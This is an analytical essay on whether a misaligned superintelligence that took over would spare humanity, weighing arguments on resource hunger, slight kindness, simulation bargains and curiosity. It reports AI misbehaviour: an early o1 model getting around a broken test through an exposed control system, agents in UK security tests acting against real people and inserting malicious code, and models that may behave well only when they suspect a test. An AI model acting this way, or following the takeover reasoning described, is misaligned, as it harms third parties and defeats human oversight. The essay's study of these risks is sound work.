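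Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the AI has less need to hurry, which weakens his argument from speed. Competing AIs could also agree to leave Earth alone, so that none gained by ruining it, but each would have to trust the others to comply.

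### Would an AI want everything?

An AI loses something by sparing people only if it has a use for more resources, so whether people have to worry about losing sunlight to an AI depends on how common insatiable goals turn out to be.

Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for an AI that is content with little. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. An AI that gives up easily can't solve hard problems, so it makes less money. Even if one company stopped there, others would keep building new ones.

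He also thinks that training on hard problems produces persistence without anyone intending it. OpenAI trained its 2024 model o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and the model learned to notice errors, go back and try other approaches. In a security test, an early version of o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake. It used that system to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

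This is good evidence of persistence, but not of an insatiable goal. The model worked around an accidental fault in the test, but once it had the text, the task was done and it didn't go on to collect more. Language models in everyday use also generally finish what someone asked for, sometimes by means the person didn't want, and then wait for another request.

Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, has a similar limit. Stockfish contests every pawn, though it has no feelings about winning. Yudkowsky points out that a version that gave pawns away when it was sure to win would be no simpler to build. But Stockfish considers only chess moves, so it never tries to get a faster computer, although that would help it win. An AI that planned over the whole world could consider getting more computers, so the same persistence would be more dangerous.

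A commenter on the essay offers a counterexample. HexHex is a program that learned to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Its training rewarded it for making a win more likely, and once a win is certain, it doesn't try to finish quickly. The developers tried penalizing long wins, but the penalty either made no difference or made the program play worse. So a program trained to be very good at something won't necessarily do it as fast or as thoroughly as possible.

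HexHex can dawdle because some positions in Hex guarantee a win. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute describes a slightly different case, the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning by at least half a point, regardless of the final margin, so it could trade a large but risky lead for a small, safe one.

An AI with a limited goal can still have unlimited use for resources, because in the real world it can never be completely certain of success. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep one data center running for a century, and it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding. If covering the surrounding farmland with backup power stations raised the chance to 99.91%, an AI that simply maximized its chance of success would do it. It could then look for the next improvement. It might also kill people who had nothing it could use,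 because they could switch the data center off.

Developers might avoid this by building a "lazy" AI, which stops once its chance of success is good enough, say 99%. Yudkowsky objects that this limit may not last, because the easiest way for such an AI to reach 99% might be to build a second AI that isn't lazy, and its goal doesn't forbid that. But the lazy AI could instead choose any of the many other plans that are good enough, and developers could prohibit it from building successors. The objection is a reason not to rely on laziness alone, but it doesn't show that every lazy AI would build an insatiable one.

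His final argument is that if training gives an AI a hundred different drives instead of one clear goal, probably at least one of them can always use a little more energy. If each drive independently has a 99% chance of being satiable, the chance that all hundred are satiable is only 37%. A single insatiable drive could lead the AI to take whatever resources the other drives left over, including Earth's sunlight, unless one of those drives weighed against it.

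An AI's drives may not be independent, since the same training shapes them all. If developers consistently rewarded the AI for stopping when a task was finished, most of its drives might share that limit. Commercial pressure works against this, because companies also want AI for jobs that never finish, such as increasing profits or making discoveries. And if AIs compete for resources, those that keep acquiring more will outnumber those that stop when they have enough, much as variants that keep more for themselves outnumber the others in Mohseni's model.

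## Would a slight concern for people be enough to save them?

Sparing people would take so little of what an AI might eventually own that even a tiny preference for or against them could decide what happens to them. The answer then depends less on economics than on what goals training leaves an AI with. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued about this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* and on a later essay in which Soares argued that concern for all kinds of minds is a human value, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by being intelligent.

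### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano guesses that an AI takeover would kill billions of people about half the time, and he thinks Soares and Yudkowsky are far too confident that it would kill everyone. He defines "kindness" as the share of its resources that a mind would use to help whatever weak beings happen to exist get what they want. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks humanity would happily spend more than that on many causes, such as protecting nature, helping aliens, or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He puts human kindness at more than a millionth. If an AI's kindness is below a trillionth, as his opponents seem to expect, then by his estimate it is at least a million times less kind than humanity.

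Humans are only one example, and people might be fooling themselves by picking a trait they happen to have, as they would be if they reasoned that AI will like art because people do. Christiano replies that any species building a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would spare it, so nobody chose this question to suit human tastes. He adds that if an AI's preferences are a messy collection of parts, each part is another chance for some small kindness. Training would put almost no pressure on the AI to lose a trait that used so few resources. Training also pushes toward kindness in ways that evolution never did, because developers have AIs imitate people and reward them for behaving considerately.

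In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares traces human kindness to particular social conditions. He points out that people can often detect cheaters, and can tell when someone wants a deal but doesn't really care about them, so people who fake concern do worse. An AI would be under similar pressure to care about people only if its developers could tell real concern from a good imitation.

Christiano thinks a long list of such conditions helps his side. If ten unrelated accidents each made people a little kinder, other minds will have had their own accidents, and there is no obvious reason why humanity's should be unusually favorable. He finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped people's feelings when they weren't very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, which could eventually remove its kindness. But this counterargument works only if kindness makes the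 AI do worse in training.

### Is concern for people as they are a narrow target?

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he objects that most of the many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of weak beings turn out badly. For example, an AI might grant wishes, and only the most careful people would use theirs without ruining themselves. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

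He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead help fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. People who met a young alien species would probably want to improve it too. An AI could have the same attitude to humans, with its own ideas about what counts as an improvement.

Christiano answered that someone who wants to help will normally try something else if the help turns out to be as unwelcome as murder. People can tell an AI what they want, and respecting others usually involves leaving them some autonomy. Another participant added that a helper worried about doing damage could leave the aliens alone. Soares was thinking of a subtler failure, in which people agree to every step but reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

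The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more plausible that a misaligned AI would alter existing people in some direction it liked instead of killing them. I think Christiano has the better argument about survival, because not wanting to die is among the easiest human preferences to notice. Soares's argument is stronger against the hope that people would live well, since that depends on which of their wishes the AI fulfills and how.

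Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubts that concern for existing people would survive much reflection. An ancient person might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky, but modern people don't feel they have given up any values. They just no longer believe those gods exist. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "weak beings" and their "preferences" were confused ideas, or that existing people deserve no more consideration than better minds it could create. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that most humans would still want to preserve existing people who wished to live, however long they thought about it. Neither can point to a mind that has done that much thinking.

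### Would a billionaire give you $77?

Yudkowsky argues the opposite. He compares an AI giving up Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault won't send you $77 just because the sum is tiny to him.

Readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at about $100 million, around 0.06% of his fortune and 1.3 million times the $77. A prediction that a man so rich would spare something for others would have been correct. They also objected that Arnault turns down individuals because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion, over three times what he has. But an AI would have only one Earth to spare, and Arnault might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

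The writer Gwern replied that this assumes humanity would be high on the AI's list of causes. Arnault's gifts go to causes he likes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame. In Gwern's parody, people beg a future "GPT-100" to spare the Earth, and it answers that they are only one of its many predecessors, and that if it gave them a planet, all the GPT-99s would want one too. Humans haven't been very generous to the species that came before them either, and their national parks are mostly on land they had little other use for.

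One answer to Gwern is that people would stand out because they started the whole process, by inventing writing, industry and finally AI. That might matter a lot to an AI that cared about its own history. An AI as generous as Arnault could support about 1.3 million causes that each needed no more sunlight than Earth receives, so humanity wouldn't need to rank near the top of its list. But if the AI had to leave a gap wide enough for people to see the whole sun, and recovered none of the light that missed Earth, the equivalent gift from Arnault would be $2.3 million, and the AI could support only about 43 such causes.

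Yudkowsky says he meant the analogy more narrowly, as a reply to people who thought a superintelligence would leave Earth alone just because the solar system is big. Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie, but whether he does depends far more on whether he wants one than on his wealth. This correctly answers the argument from size. It doesn't show that an AI wouldn't want to spare people, and Arnault's donations are a reason not to read it that way.

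### How slight concern can fail

An AI that cared a little about people could still let them die if sparing them meant giving up something it valued more. Suppose it valued humanity's survival as much as a billion stars. If keeping Earth livable delayed its expansion by a month, it would lose tens of billions of stars, so it would let people die. If it instead reserved a billionth of everything it would ever own for weaker beings, that share would be about 60 times as large as the loss from the same delay.

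One critic thinks that optimists confuse these two kinds of concern. Someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless they got tired of peaches. Greenblatt replied that he means the second kind, which seems natural to him. Few people, even among those who try to do the most good overall, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But people have never faced that choice, and nobody knows which kind of concern training would produce in an AI.

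An AI that had reserved a share of its resources for people might still fail to spend it in time. Greenblatt has suggested that a caring AI could concentrate on gaining power first, so competition needn't eliminate its concern. But it can't put off keeping people alive the way it can put off most other spending. If rivals forced it to let the oceans boil, the only people left to help would be any it had sheltered or stored as records.

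Another aim can also outweigh an AI's concern for people. Suppose an AI would give up at most a billionth of its resources to save humanity. If killing everyone raised its chance of keeping control from 99.9% to 99.91%, the expected gain would be a ten-thousandth of everything it hoped to own, or 100,000 times what it would give up to save them. Slight concern is therefore least likely to protect people during a takeover, when they are still a threat.

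If a slight preference for preserving people can determine what happens to Earth, other slight preferences might too, such as turning it into one giant data center, restoring its ecosystems or making it as law-abiding as possible. Greenblatt points out that an AI could often satisfy such a preference and still preserve people, for instance by using the planet and keeping people alive in shelters. People would then survive but lose almost everything else they value about Earth.

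The remaining danger is that the AI cares about a distorted version of people. Soares compares this to humans who preserve a wilderness but redesign it so that no animal suffers. An AI that had learned to seek approval might fill computers with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. One that had learned from human writing might prefer beings that produced such text better than people do. More concern would help with the other two problems but could make this one worse, because the AI would have more reason to replace real people.

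### What current models show

Security tests provide some evidence on whether concern for people restrains AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff noticed unusual data transfers during one such test on July 28 and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behavior. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

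In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of why that model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had done so. The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't make it attack less often. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

So the model could recognize the harm, but knowing that the victim was real didn't make it hold back while pursuing a task. It seems that either another aim outweighed the model's concern, or the model could describe concern without having much. This is only one model in an unusual setting, and breaking into software is very different from killing people. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not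 care about the victim at all.

### Would an AI behave well in case someone was watching?

That suspicion is the basis of a separate argument for survival, which doesn't require the AI to care about people. An AI that had just taken over might wonder whether its world was a simulation, built by someone who wanted to see how it would behave. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed it in the book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

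Matolcsi proposes that if people manage to build an aligned superintelligence, they should later use a little of their wealth to simulate many civilizations that are about to build AGI. If a misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations and commits itself to leaving the humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the people running the simulation give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or checks whether its world is real before committing itself, it gets at most a computer to run on.

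An AI in the real world that knew of this plan couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of the simulations. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing people would lose it one planet if the world is real and gain it ten if the world is simulated, so an AI that simply wanted as many planets as possible should spare them when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi says this is essentially acausal trade, a deal between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. The people in worlds where alignment succeeded would pay to rescue those in worlds where it failed.

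Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough to offer. If people succeed in only one world for every 2⁷⁵ in which they fail, the survivors couldn't secure even one star for each of the others, even by offering everything they had. Matolcsi thinks success can't be that rare, since wars, illnesses and other accidents could easily change the outcome. Soares answers that the outcome may already be nearly settled, even if nobody knows what it is. But Soares's objection works only if success is extraordinarily rare. If people succeeded in one world in a million, they would have to offer a little over a million planets for each Earth spared, which is still negligible compared with the 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach.

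It is less clear that people would keep the promise. Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, points out that nobody today can bind their descendants to it, any more than a child can bind an adult to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi agrees that no such promise is binding, but thinks an adult would usually keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures, which is closer to his proposal. Another participant points out that the AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise. If it assigned a 50% chance that they would, the threshold would rise only from 1/11 to 1/6. Some people would object to giving up any planets, because those planets could support happy lives.

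One critic noted that a victorious AI could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humans. Matolcsi thinks people could outbid it, because some would give far more than one planet to save an Earth, while an AI that just wanted planets would not. Soares adds that other AIs elsewhere might make competing offers for the same resources. The argument gives an AI some reason for caution, but only if the AI reasons about simulations roughly as Matolcsi hopes and takes friendly simulators more seriously than all the other kinds.

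In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes deliberately giving AIs this belief through a worldview called Simulation Theology. The proposal draws on research on psychopaths, who behave less antisocially when they believe that they are constantly monitored and that consequences are certain. A superintelligence could question this worldview as it would any other, so the protection might fail when people needed it most.

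Aliens might also pay for people to be preserved. An AI that expected to meet aliens eventually might keep people alive, or store records of their brains, in the hope of selling them. Soares finds the sale of records plausible, but he thinks most people would call it death if their bodies were destroyed and a copy woke up in an alien zoo a billion years later. The aliens would also have to want these particular humans, because if they only wanted more happy beings to exist, they could create some themselves.

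### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone beyond recognition without their consent. He considers three causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
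|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes Earth unlivable | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or transformed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if growth doesn't cause extinction | Not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The first row depends on slight concern. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, whether because they care about people themselves or because they expect someone else to pay. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is too impatient, is in a race with others, or never gets around to acting on it. Human organizations are often bad at carrying out very minor aims, even ones that take very few resources, and an AI might be too. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. He raises this slightly because some AIs might care much more, and others might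 not want rapid growth.

An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth as it is. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Sheltering people while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping only digital copies of them would take perhaps a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people would have reason to choose the option that used the fewest resources, so people might survive in conditions that few of them would want.

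Greenblatt describes these as rough notes, and nearly everything in the first row depends on the 85%. One reader thought the chance of even slight concern was at most 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% and leaving the rest of that calculation unchanged lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70% to 12%. Another participant, using different assumptions, expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover.

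## Would AI keep people because they are interesting?

Even an AI that gave human welfare no weight might want people around because it found them interesting. Writers who hope for this usually rely on one of two motives. An AI might value variety and discovery in themselves, as a birdwatcher values seeing a rare bird. Or it might want something unrelated, such as gold, and study people to learn things that would help it get more. The second motive might protect people only temporarily, since the AI could stop studying them once it had learned what it needed.

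### Musk's case for a curious AI

In April 2023, Elon Musk announced plans for an AI that would seek the truth above all. He said such an AI is "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity*. That July, while presenting his new company xAI, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would favor people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because then someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

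Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe. Musk thinks an AI with that mission would want intelligence to last and spread, because nobody can understand anything without existing. He thinks it would also want to know what becomes of humanity, and would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He argues that killing everyone would free up material for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose whatever it could have learned from people. Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are, so his argument is about how they might survive after losing control.

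Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered truths about nature while working for brutal governments, so an AI could seek scientific truth without having good values. He also said that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could make from the same matter. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull, and added that he was offering "only probabilities".

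Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that the AI could make its robots different from one another. He also notes that Musk switches between two goals for the AI. An AI that wanted to see interesting things might keep people, but one that wanted to understand the universe could most easily answer the question of where humanity is going by making sure humanity has no future.

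It is also unclear how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander writes that developers can reward an AI for behavior that looks curious, such as finding lost Mayan cities or sending probes to Neptune's moons. But the AI might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could know best if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is trying to understand.

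Musk told Patel that xAI was building tools to trace a model's mistakes, and any attempts to deceive, back to their source in its training. Such tools could help xAI check whether its model, Grok, has the values Musk wants. But Mowshowitz reports that xAI's safety team has left, and that Musk responded by calling safety teams powerless and saying safety is everyone's job at xAI.

Musk has since merged xAI into SpaceX, and he still makes the argument. In an October 2026 interview, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in edited form as *Musk on Superintelligence and Embodied Intelligence* (2026), he said that a curious AI would see civilization as a valuable sample. He expected it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting boundaries and otherwise leaving them alone. In another podcast, covered in December by the Chinese site ifeng in *Musk Says Superintelligence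 Will Far Surpass Humans* (2026), he guessed why aliens haven't visited. They might be like sailors who see an island of chimpanzees and sail on because there is nothing to discuss. That guess doesn't fit well with the idea that a far superior mind would find people fascinating.

### Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber's version has the advantage of a precise definition. In the theory of curiosity that he has developed since about 1990, a learner finds an observation interesting if it helps the learner describe its data more briefly. In its simplest form:

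reward = memory needed before learning − memory needed after learning

Suppose an AI needs 100 units of memory to store a year of recordings from a city. It then works out how people choose their routes to work, which lets it store the same recordings in 70 units, so it earns a reward of 30. It earns nothing from random noise, because noise has no pattern that would let the AI store it in less memory. It also earns nothing from a city it already understands as well as it can, however complicated life there may be.

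This definition answers another of Alexander's worries, that an AI that loved complexity might replace people with random noise. But it also limits how long people would stay interesting, because the new things they kept doing would hold the AI's attention only while they revealed patterns it hadn't already found.

Schmidhuber accepts this. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins, but would lose interest once they understood them and would then learn most from other AIs. The headline of an interview with him in The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, sounds reassuring but doesn't mention this loss of interest. In the 2025 Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he still expected AI scientists to be fascinated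 by their origins and motivated to protect life.

He thinks people could survive the loss of interest too. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that people pay little attention to ants but don't set out to kill them, and that ants still far outnumber people. But ants can live in the fields and cities that people have built over their habitats. People couldn't survive if an AI boiled the oceans or darkened the sky, so an AI that had lost interest in them could still kill them.

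### People as objects of study

An AI could have the second motive without valuing curiosity. In a 2012 online discussion about whether AI would need people, one participant argued that many kinds of superintelligence would preserve human history, even one that wanted only gold atoms. An AI that might meet aliens would want to predict what they were like, and its own origins would be its best evidence of how a species comes to build AI. It would therefore study those origins intensely and run simulations of them. The participant didn't claim this was true of every superintelligence, or even of 99% of those that people are likely to build.

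Others in the discussion accepted the motive but doubted that it would protect many people. An AI would learn less from each additional resource it put into predicting aliens, so it would probably devote only a tiny share of its resources to the task. If it simulated history accurately, the simulated people would have lives as short and hard as most lives in history. One critic thought a single generation of living people would provide more than enough data, while the participant who had proposed the motive thought the research might continue for billions of years.

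Even if an AI could always learn more from humans, they might not be the best subject to study. The AI could learn about aliens by examining other AIs, studying animals, or designing new species to test a hypothesis. It could also raise a few humans and experiment on them, which might teach it more than observing a history that happened only once. The strongest counterargument is that human history can't be recovered once it is lost, so an AI would be foolish to destroy the evidence. That is a good reason to keep records, but a much weaker reason to keep people alive.

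Alexander thinks an AI that was curious for its own sake would behave in much the same way. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He thinks it would more likely scan everyone, destroy their bodies, run some simulations that need little computing power, and move on to another subject.

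### Letters to future AIs

Several people have addressed arguments of this kind to future AIs, hoping that developers would include the text in training data. An early example is Turchin (2017), *Message to Any Future AI*. The economist James Miller and three co-authors followed with a letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023), which gives more than a dozen reasons to spare humanity. Some concern simulations or aliens, but the first is option value, the value of keeping a choice open. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers must expect to learn much more than it knows now. It might later discover a use for people, and bringing them back could take more resources than keeping them. The letter also offers the AI more training data and asks for a few centuries in which people could look for other ways to be useful.

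In a revised letter, Chakrabarti (2025) says more about what makes people distinctive. Chakrabarti argues that human thinking might complement the AI's. Among billions of people, a few produce ideas unlike anything before them, and the others sustain the civilization that makes those ideas possible. Studying humanity could also help an AI understand other intelligent species that evolved. Miller mainly asks the AI not to kill people, but Chakrabarti also asks it not to enslave them or make them suffer more than they do now. Chakrabarti requests only a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years. A third letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, appeals only to usefulness and suggests that people might notice the AI's blind spots.

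One reader of Miller's letter answered in the role of an AI that only wanted to make squiggles. The reader wrote that this AI would keep people while it was unsure whether they might help, since this would take few resources. But it would eventually become capable enough to work out the best strategy, and people shouldn't expect its uncertainty to save them for long. Another reader worried that a successful letter might persuade an AI to keep people alive in conditions that made life not worth living.

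A superintelligence would presumably have thought of all these arguments already. The letters are more likely to affect a less capable AI that is still in training, by making it slightly more inclined to value people. Even then, they would be a tiny part of its training data.

### Interesting compared with what?

Yudkowsky and Soares think these arguments make the wrong comparison. An AI would keep people only if they were the best use of the resources they take up, not merely good for its goal. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates this with symmetry, since few people feel strongly enough about it to cloud their judgment.

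Suppose training produces a superintelligence that values symmetry. It might not keep people, even though their bodies are roughly symmetrical and they make symmetrical objects such as car wheels. It could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical and turn their cities into factories that make symmetrical objects faster.

Suppose the AI has an unusual idea of symmetry and ranks the human form above everything else. It could still replace the people alive today with clones of the most symmetrical person, and store the clones compactly to fit in more. For today's people to live freely and well, the AI's taste would have to favor humans over all other objects, the humans alive today over all other possible humans, and free humans over stored ones.

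The same reasoning applies if the AI values truth or interesting things. An AI that wanted to know as many truths as possible could do endless arithmetic. If it wanted the kinds of truths that people discuss, it could generate them without people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence may not have a drive like curiosity. Chess programs win without feeling dedication, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without being fascinated by anything.

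### What would the AI keep?

An AI could satisfy its interest in people in several ways, and most of them would leave very few people alive.

| What the AI keeps | What it could learn from this | Who stays alive |
|---|---|---|
| All of humanity, left alone | How a whole civilization develops | Everyone |
| A random sample of three million | How people vary, including most rare traits | About 1 person in 2,700 |
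| A few thousand in captivity | How human bodies and minds respond to experiments | About 1 person in a million |
| Simulations | How people might act in invented situations | Nobody in the flesh |
| Records | What people and their world were like | Nobody |

The figure of three million is the sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one person with any given trait that occurs once in a million people. Many questions need far fewer people. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to measure how common an opinion or illness is to within about one percentage point.

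Records of people would be far more compact than the people. A human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ connections between its cells. Nobody knows how many bytes it would take to describe each connection, but if ten were enough, records of eight billion brains would take up 8 × 10²⁵ bytes. Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 2 × 10¹⁷ bytes per gram, so the records would fit in roughly 400 tonnes of DNA, about a millionth of the mass of the people. They would also need no farmland, sunlight or supervision.

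Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that valued people as relics might preserve their brains "in amber" or keep a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run simulated people under controlled conditions. They can't rule this out, but they mostly expect the AI to kill everyone.

Human collectors have behaved similarly. Museums and private collectors were interested in the great auk, a large flightless seabird, but dead specimens were enough for them, and they offered more for these as the bird became rare in the nineteenth century. In 1844, hunters on an Icelandic island killed the last known breeding pair for a dealer, and a museum in Copenhagen still has the birds' organs.

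### Why being valued for one trait isn't enough

If the AI did need living specimens, it might keep people the way egg producers keep hens, whose comfort matters to the business only as far as it affects how many eggs they lay. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that farms come under pressure to treat hens better because some people care about the hens themselves. Once people had lost control, an AI would face such pressure only if other powerful AIs cared about people.

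Animals lose their freedom even on farms where the owners know them individually. Cattle farmers decide which bulls and cows may breed, because the wrong pairing would reduce future profits.

An AI that valued people for being interesting might treat them worse than one that valued them for their labor. Contented people might bore it, so it could breed people for strange behavior or start a war to see what happened. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very happy rats, learned what they wanted to know, and went back to testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

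### Originals, variety and reserves

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that some things are valuable because they are originals. A museum wouldn't swap the Mona Lisa for a perfect copy. Similarly, an AI might want to know what humanity will actually do next. No record contains that, and a simulation would show only what people might do. Such an AI would have a reason to keep all of humanity alive and to leave people alone, because interference would spoil what it wanted to observe.

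If an AI kept people because they were interesting, they might live about as well as they did before AI, though the AI wouldn't cure their diseases or stop their wars. If it valued real people for their own sake, it might preserve them indefinitely. But this requires a very particular taste, and an AI that studied people only for practical reasons could use a good simulation instead.

A more general reason to keep some people is variety. The AI may find each additional example of the same thing less interesting than the last, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest if the AI always wants more of whatever it likes best. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the number of people adds one unit of interest. Adding one person to *n* people then adds about 0.43/*n* units. If using that person's resources for something else would add a millionth of a unit, the AI would keep about 430,000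 people, or one in 18,000 of those now alive.

Musk could reply that the AI's other projects would also become less interesting as they grew. If the AI valued a trillion kinds of things in exactly this way, it would do best to divide its resources equally among them. A trillionth of the sun's output is enough to grow food for eight billion people. So an AI that valued variety could keep everyone alive, even if it had a great many other interests. But the AI would have to count living people as a separate kind of thing from simulations and records of them, and it could still replace the present population with more varied humans.

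Even an AI with no taste for variety has a reason to wait before getting rid of people, because it can't be sure they won't be useful later. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, it should do so whenever it sees more than a one-in-a-million chance that they will later bring it a benefit worth a thousandth of its resources. Musk makes a related point in the December podcast, where he calls people a safety net because they have proved themselves reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence hasn't. This is a good reason for people to want humanity to continue, but it would protect them only if the AI shared it. An AI could also preserve most of its options by keeping only a small group of people, or records detailed enough to recreate them. Its reason to wait also weakens as it learns more, so uncertainty might protect people for years or centuries but probably not forever.

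Musk's example of chimpanzees is the best evidence that a more intelligent species can protect a weaker one. People have set aside reserves for them, and in 2015 the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop using them in research. But there were probably about a million chimpanzees in 1900, and there are now between 170,000 and 300,000, because people have cleared their forests and hunted them. Most of the reserves are less than a century old. Many of the people who fund the reserves also care about the animals' welfare, which an indifferent AI wouldn't.

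Chimpanzees also pose no threat to humanity as a whole, whereas people could threaten an AI by building a second superintelligence. Smallpox may be a closer comparison in that respect. After vaccination wiped out the disease, governments kept frozen samples of the virus for research in two guarded laboratories.
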